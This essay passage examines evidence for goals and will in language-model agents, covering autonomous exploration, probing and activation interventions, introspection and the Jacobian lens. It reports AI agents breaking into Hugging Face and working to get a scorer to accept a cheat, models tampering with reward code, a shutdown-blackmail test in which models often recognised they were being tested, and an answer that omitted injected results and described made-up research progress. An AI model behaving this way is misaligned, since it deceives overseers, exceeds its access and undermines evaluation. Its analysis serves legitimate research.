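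One o3 agent began by reading about ant colonies, or at least writing down what it knew about them. Ants find good routes by following scent trails, and the agent thought of adding a negative scent that warns others away. Over the next cycles it worked out the mathematics and wrote a program to test the idea. It couldn't run the program, so it went through the code step by step and found four mistakes. A Gemini agent incorrectly predicted its first action in its next cycle, then decided to predict only the general kind of action it would take.

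No agent asked for more abilities, complained about its limits or tried to keep running after the session ended. Szeider thinks that training on human writing explains the patterns better than self-awareness does.

The o3 agent's project is reasonable evidence of a represented goal, because the agent organised its work around the idea of a negative scent for several cycles without anyone having suggested it. The project is weaker evidence of initiative. The agent chose its topic, but its instructions described it as "designed for continuous exploration" and required it to choose what to explore, so exploring was in effect its task. The software also restarted it every time it stopped.

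The consistency between runs also needs some caution, because Szeider set the temperature at or near zero, which by itself makes runs of the same model more alike. The low temperature can't fully explain the consistency, since Grok 4 ran at a temperature of zero and still did something different each time. Three runs per model are also too few to show that a model always behaves in one way.

Such an experiment would be more informative if it gave the agent a reason to stop. An experimenter could interrupt the ant project with an unrelated job and wait to see whether the agent went back to the ants. She could also offer it an easier task. If the agent returned to the ants under several differently worded instructions, including some that never mentioned exploration, it would be harder to attribute the project to the prompt.

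### Acting against instructions

Many people would take disobedience as the clearest sign of a will. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI said they did so to steal solutions to the test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research later concluded that the agents instead wanted to understand how the program that scored their answers worked, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. One of the investigators, Greenblatt (2026), writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents found a way to cheat within four hours and then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it.

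The agents may have had a goal of their own, since nobody had asked them to study the scorer and they kept at it for days. Alternatively, they may have been doing more of what had earned rewards in training, which had rewarded them for passing tests.

These readings are compatible, because the first is that the agents had a goal and the second explains where it might have come from. The farmer whose parents trained her for the farm still wants to farm. The remaining dispute is whether the agents represented the scorer's approval as something to bring about or merely had habits that had helped them pass earlier tests. Days of work on one particular scorer are hard to explain by habit alone, since habits formed on other tests would not have fitted it so well. That favours a represented goal, but the goal could have been narrow, and the work doesn't show that the agents had compared passing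 the test with anything else they cared about.

Experimental evidence suggests that training can produce such behaviour. Schulz and Scheuber describe work by Denison and colleagues, who trained models on a series of tasks in which the models could get the reward without doing the task. Afterwards, the models occasionally rewrote a mock-up of the code that calculated their reward, although nothing in their training had described doing so.

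At least one agent in the Hugging Face incident refused to join in. *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, a web page, quotes it as calling another agent's actions malicious. So a history of reward for passing tests did not determine what every agent would do. The refusal could be a sign of choosing for reasons, but the agents might also have acted differently because they had read different messages, or because of chance in how their words were sampled.

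What the agents wrote is also imperfect evidence, since noze reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. A devaluation test would be more direct. Experimenters could tell copies of the agents, in a sealed environment, that nobody will use or record the score. If the copies lost interest in the scorer, they were probably after the score. If they carried on, they might be acting from habit, want to understand the scorer for its own sake, or not believe what they had been told.

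### Other explanations of the same behaviour

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that an agent that fails a test may have the goal but lack the ability. An agent in the token game might want only blue tokens but have forgotten which command produces them. Schulz and Scheuber would therefore also test whether it knows what each command earns. Everitt and colleagues addressed the problem by measuring each skill separately, but this assumes that a model tries its hardest on a single small task.

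Success is also ambiguous, because different goals can produce the same behaviour. The mouse whose cheese always lay under a lamp could have been seeking either the cheese or the lamp. Moving the lamp separates those two goals, but other pairs of goals will still produce the same behaviour in every situation the experimenter has tried.

Bellot and colleagues (2025) express this difficulty mathematically in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. They take one model of an agent's situation and construct a second that also fits everything observed so far. The two differ only in unobserved cases, where the second sets the outcome to 0 or 1 as the argument requires. Past behaviour can't show which model is correct.

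Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether by watching behaviour or by looking for goals inside a model. They suggest studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations of many agents. They are right that the researcher chooses which goals to consider, but the machine's behaviour still determines whether her predictions come true, as with Dennett's intentional stance. Psychologists face the same problem with rats and people, but they have still ruled out many explanations of what a rat is after.

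A further problem, which hardly arises with rats, is that language models have learned from countless descriptions of people who want things, weigh options and change their minds. In one experiment that Schulz and Scheuber discuss, GPT-4 gave far more anxious answers to a questionnaire after reading about a traumatic event, and calmer ones after then reading a relaxation exercise. When Schulz and Scheuber showed the texts to three models from other developers and asked how a person would score, all three predicted the rise and fall in anxiety and the approximate size of each. The experiment can't show whether GPT-4 was in a state like anxiety or was continuing the text as human writing would suggest.

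Schulz and Scheuber reviewed 43 studies that described machines in psychiatric terms or produced comparable states in them. None of the studies of machines trained on text had tested and ruled out the possibility that the machine was reproducing patterns from that text. This explanation also applies to choosing. A model that prefers saving a child to saving a computer file gives the answer most writing would lead us to expect, and an agent that contemplates its own existence when left alone behaves like many machines in fiction.

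When a model's answers can be predicted from human writing, they are poor evidence that it has preferences. They don't prove that it has none, since a model with preferences might give the same answers. Better evidence would come from behaviour that is hard to predict from human writing, such as how an agent treats invented tokens whose value it has learned only by using them.

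## What can a machine's internal workings and self-reports show?

Two programs can make the same moves through a maze for different reasons. One has learned a separate reaction to each pattern of walls and has no internal state that stands for the position of the exit. The other has such a state and works out its moves from it. Someone watching might never be able to tell them apart. But if a researcher changed the state so that it stood for another square, the second program should head for that square, even though there is no exit there.

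Researchers can therefore look inside a system to tell whether it represents a goal or only has a useful reflex. This is easier with language models than with animals, because they can record every number a model computes, change any of them, and run the model again on the same input.

### Reading a state and changing it

A language model processes text in stages called layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every piece of text in the input. In GPT-OSS-20B, a model OpenAI released for anyone to run, each list has 2,880 numbers.

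Researchers read information out of activations by training a second, much smaller program called a probe. They might give the model thousands of mazes, record its activations, and train the probe to locate each exit from the activations alone. If the probe also succeeds with new mazes, the activations contain information about the exit. The model may not use that information, though, just as the stains on a smoker's fingers show that he smokes but don't cause his cough.

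To find out whether a model uses an internal state, researchers have to change that state and see whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. For example, they can record activations while the model works on one maze and insert them while it works on another. If the model then makes the move that suits the first maze, the inserted state helped to cause the move. A represented goal has to help cause behaviour, so a probe alone cannot establish that a system has such a goal.

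### An agent in a maze

Raghu Arghal and colleagues used both methods in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave GPT-OSS-20B text grids ranging from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and told it to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible. The model had the whole grid as input and chose one move at a time.

The agent made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Rotating a grid, reflecting it or swapping the start with the goal made no significant difference, so the agent was not just relying on a tendency to go right or down.

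In some grids, a locked door blocked the way, and the agent had to fetch a key first. It succeeded in all 100 runs. This shows that it can take a detour to reach a later goal, but its instructions had told it to get the key, open the door and then go to the goal.

Arghal and colleagues then removed the door, making the key useless. The agent still nearly always reached the goal, but it picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. When two routes were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them, it picked up the key 67% of the time. Something besides the stated goal was therefore influencing its moves. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The instructions may also have contributed, since they explained at length how keys work even when there was no door. The agent's tendency to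 go for the key resembles a habit, but a weak one, because it left the key alone in 83% of runs.

The researchers also trained a probe to identify what was in each square, using activations from just before the model started to reason. It was right about 70% of the time, and 75.7% of the time on 11 by 11 grids. A simpler probe, which could only add up the activations with fixed weights, was right 39.1% of the time. The first probe's map usually put the agent and the goal within two steps of their true positions, but it often got the walls wrong. This shows that the model keeps information about where the goal is, but not that it treats that square as a goal, since the map contains walls too.

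Arghal and colleagues next compared the agent's mistakes with this map. A move that is wrong on the real grid might be right on the agent's own map, just as a woman who misremembers an address may walk to the wrong street while still trying to reach her friend's house. On average, 57.9% of the agent's wrong moves were right on its own map, which suggests that many of its failures came from an inaccurate map and not from the lack of a goal.

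That evidence is only suggestive. Often two of the four directions are equally good, so an inaccurate map will make some wrong moves look right by chance. The agent's moves also fitted the real grid better than they fitted the map (about 87% against 82.5%), so the probe had not recovered exactly what the agent was acting on.

The interventions used pairs of grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal, so that the best move also differed. In 456 attempts, inserting activations from one grid at a single layer while the model processed the other never changed the agent's move. Inserting them at all layers at once always changed it. When the same move was best in both grids, the agent made that move in all 144 trials, so the procedure had not simply disrupted the model.

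However, changing every layer over the text of the grid is nearly the same as showing the model the other grid, and changing every layer just before the answer is nearly the same as giving it the other answer. The result confirms that the moves depend on the grid, but it does not show that the map or any particular state representing the goal produces them. Arghal and colleagues say that establishing this causal link remains an open problem.

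### Planning a rhyme

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a clearer case, in which Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line ending with "a starving rabbit". The researchers found internal states for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Since a language model produces one word at a time, it could instead have started the line without a candidate ending and looked for a rhyme only when it reached the end.

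They then suppressed the state for "rabbit", and the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. They also inserted the state for "rabbit" or "green" while the model wrote a sample of 25 other poems, and it ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. It usually adjusted the rest of the line to fit, so that a poem about moonlight moved to a meadow when the planned word was "green". In the carrot poem, the change worked only when they made it at the line break.

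Before the model begins a line, it has a state that represents the line's last word, and this state affects the words leading up to it. The "rabbit" state, for example, helped produce the word "like", which prepares for the comparison with a rabbit. This fits the definition of a represented goal, and nobody had asked for a rabbit. By contrast, nobody has found a state in a blue tit building her first nest that represents eggs and guides the building. The model's goal is small, though. It is more like having the finished nest in mind than the eggs, because the experiment does not show that the model represented anything the poem was for.

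It is also unclear how common such planning is. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In *What's the plan?*, Maar and colleagues (2026) report that they could alter planned rhymes in 23 other models by changing the models' activations.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, show why it matters where researchers change a model's activations. In the largest models of three families, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from activations at the line break. But when they replaced those activations with ones from a poem with a different rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B tended to follow the new rhyme, up to 63% of the time. The other two hardly changed because they were still relying on the last word of the first line. The information at the line break predicted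 their rhymes but did little to produce them. A researcher who had used only probes might have credited all three models with a plan at the line break.

### Why "I chose it" proves little

A language model could learn to write "I chose" without ever having compared two options, because it learns from human writing. As Axios' *Anthropic says its Claude models show signs of introspection* (2025) points out, that writing includes many people reflecting on their own thoughts. So although asking a machine is much easier than examining its internal workings, its answer may not show whether it made a choice.

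Lindsey and colleagues found a simple case in which a model's account of itself was false. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it correctly answered 95. When they asked how, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Inside the model, one set of states represented a sum near 92 while another represented a final digit of 5, and together they produced 95. The model had learned to explain addition from people's explanations, which is not how it had learned to add.

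A machine that explains its behavior incorrectly may still have an inner process behind that behavior. Many people who ride a bicycle well could not say correctly how they keep their balance. But because explanations can be false, we need some way to tell a report that depends on an inner state from one that merely sounds right.

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, proposes four conditions for a genuine report. If a meeting-booking agent reports that it meant to offer Thursday, then:

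1. The report must be accurate.
2. It must depend on the state it describes, so that the agent would have reported something else if it had meant to offer Tuesday.
3. This dependence must run through the inside of the model. The agent must not simply read "Thursday" in its earlier output and infer that it meant it.
4. The agent must have registered that it was in this state before or while reporting it. A mere impulse to write "Thursday" is not enough.

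Anscombe's detective, who works out what a man is doing by watching him, would fail the third condition even if his notes were perfect.

### Planting a thought

A researcher has to know what a model's inner state is to check a report against it, so Lindsey inserted a known one. He recorded Claude Opus 4.1's activations for a text in capital letters and subtracted those for a control text, which left a pattern associated with capitals. He then told the model that he might insert a thought into its activations, inserted this pattern, and asked whether it noticed anything. The model replied that it did, and connected the thought with loudness or shouting.

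The model reported this before the pattern had affected its writing, so it could not have worked out the answer by reading its own words. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named planted concepts about 20% of the time when Lindsey used the most effective layer and strength. In 100 trials with nothing planted, the models never claimed to detect anything. Because they failed to report planted concepts about 80% of the time, their reports are not a very useful guide to what a model is doing, but the lack of false alarms shows that they were not just saying yes to please the questioner. Lindsey warns that the models may have made up other details, such as how intense the thought felt, and he did not directly show that they met his fourth condition.

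In another experiment, closer to the question of will, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's answer and then asked about it. The model said the word was an accident. But when he also inserted the pattern for "bread" into the model's activations from before the word appeared, it accepted the word as intended. The written conversation was the same in both cases, so the model was not judging what it had meant from the text alone, which is more than Anscombe's detective could do. The judgement can still go wrong, since the model took responsibility for a word that a researcher had written.

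Lindsey also tested whether models could control their inner states. He asked them to write an unrelated sentence while either thinking or not thinking about aquariums. The internal pattern for aquariums was stronger when he told them to think about aquariums, but it was above its normal level in both cases. Offering a reward instead of an instruction had a similar effect. The models had some control over an inner state, but they were doing what someone else wanted, so they were not governing their own motives.

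Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with large open models and also found that the models could detect that something unusual had happened, even when they could not reliably identify what it was. Such a model might correctly report that something had interfered with its choice of Thursday but still give an unreliable account of why it chose that day.

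According to Transformer's *Claude can identify its 'intrusive thoughts'*, Lindsey was struck that the ability "emerged without training". That seems true only in the sense that nobody trained the models for it specifically. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) found no such ability in open models that had only been pretrained, and traced it to later training that teaches a model to prefer some responses to others.

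### Words the model could have said

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for inner states that a model could put into words, whether or not it does. They used a method called the Jacobian lens, which measures how a small change in the activations at one layer affects the activations at the last layer, for the same piece of text and for later ones. They averaged this effect over a thousand texts:

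*J* = average of (∂*h*_final ÷ ∂*h*)

Here *h* stands for the activations at the layer being studied and *h*_final for those at the last layer. Multiplying *h* by *J* estimates what *h* will contribute to the last layer. The model's final step then converts this estimate into a score for every word. The highest-scoring words are those that *h* makes the model more likely to use, immediately or later.

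For example, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens picked out "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced the state for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a hidden step like this, such replacements produced the matching answer 70% of the time.

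They also tested a simple decision. A model read a list of earlier choices between A and B, ending with A, and was told that the last result had made it either happy or sad. It then had to consider whether to repeat that choice or switch. The lens picked out words such as "repeat" after the happy result, when the model answered A, and words such as "switch" after the sad result, when it answered B. Swapping the two inner states reversed both answers.

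This is good evidence that a state representing a strategy can determine which option a model takes. Because the state also depended on the reported result, the model's behavior resembles choosing for reasons. But the prompt supplied the options, the result and the happiness, so we learn little from the experiment about whether the model had aims of its own.

In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced the lens's state for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked, the model said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote in fluent Spanish. The state that controlled its report was not what kept it writing in Spanish. Similarly, an agent's account of why it chose Thursday could depend on one state while a different state produced the choice.

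These results call for caution. The lens selects states by their effect on what a model will say, so it is partly true by definition that changing them alters the model's reports, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. The changes in silent reasoning are more informative, but when the researchers exchanged countries, months, animals or numbers in a wider range of questions, the answer changed as expected in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the change.

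The lens also works with single words or pieces of words. "Everyone is free on Thursday" is a reason for booking Thursday, but the words "free" and "Thursday" alone are not, because the agent could also have them in mind if nobody were free. Gurnee and colleagues extended the method to some short phrases, but even a phrase isn't a reason unless it is clear how the model uses it.

The title refers to a theory in neuroscience that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues found a partial counterpart in Claude but take no position on whether Claude has experiences, a question that may or may not matter for a will. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which reproduces a small example with an open model, also concludes that the results don't settle the question. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) write in *Does Claude possess a conscious global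 workspace?* that they had several rounds of discussion with Lindsey before the study was published, and that Anthropic's report changed partly in response to their queries.

### Does written reasoning drive the choice?

Written reasoning is better evidence than an explanation given afterwards if it leads to the choice, but the real work could also happen elsewhere.

Gurnee and colleagues found that written reasoning helps a model work out its answers, at least in arithmetic. They suppressed the most active states they could find with the lens and gave Sonnet 4.5 school mathematics problems. The model's performance fell much less when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer immediately. It apparently used the text to keep track of results that it would otherwise have had to hold in its activations, much as people use pencil and paper.

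The maze experiment's results are more mixed. Before GPT-OSS-20B had written any reasoning, a probe could predict its first move 41.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. After the reasoning, this rose to 66.5%, while the accuracy of the map fell from 75% to 60%. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model from representing the grid to selecting its next move. The early predictions do not prove that the model had already decided, because the probe may have predicted a likely move from information about the grid.

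A stronger test is to remove a reason and see whether the choice changes. Gurnee and colleagues did this with a fictional scenario in which Sonnet 4.5 handles a company's email and learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In 180 runs, the model never attempted blackmail, and in 71% of them it wrote that the situation was a test. When the researchers suppressed the model's inner states for words such as "fake" and "fictional", it mentioned a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

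So when the model wrote that it was in a test, this reflected something that affected its behaviour but only partly explained it. Even without those states, the model refused in 93% of runs, usually writing that blackmail was wrong. The experiment did not remove this moral reasoning in the same way, so it cannot show whether the reasoning caused the refusals or merely accompanied them.

A model's answer can also leave out important information. In one safety test, Claude Opus 4.5 searched for recent research on how AI models work and received invented results claiming that Anthropic had closed its research team. Its answer did not mention these results and described research progress that the model had made up. While the model was reading the results, the lens picked out "fake", "injection" and "fraud". The answer gave no sign that the model had recognised the results as a trick. Gurnee and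 colleagues think this recognition is why it left them out. They also found that well-practised processing may not pass through the states the lens detects, so the lens can miss things too.

Training a model to say certain things about its reasons can nonetheless affect what it does. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour then improved even when nobody interrupted, although they had not trained that behaviour directly. Suppressing the inner states that the training had added, such as those for "honest" and "integrity", largely reversed the improvement. Training Claude to say that it endorses its constitution may likewise give it some of the states it claims to have.
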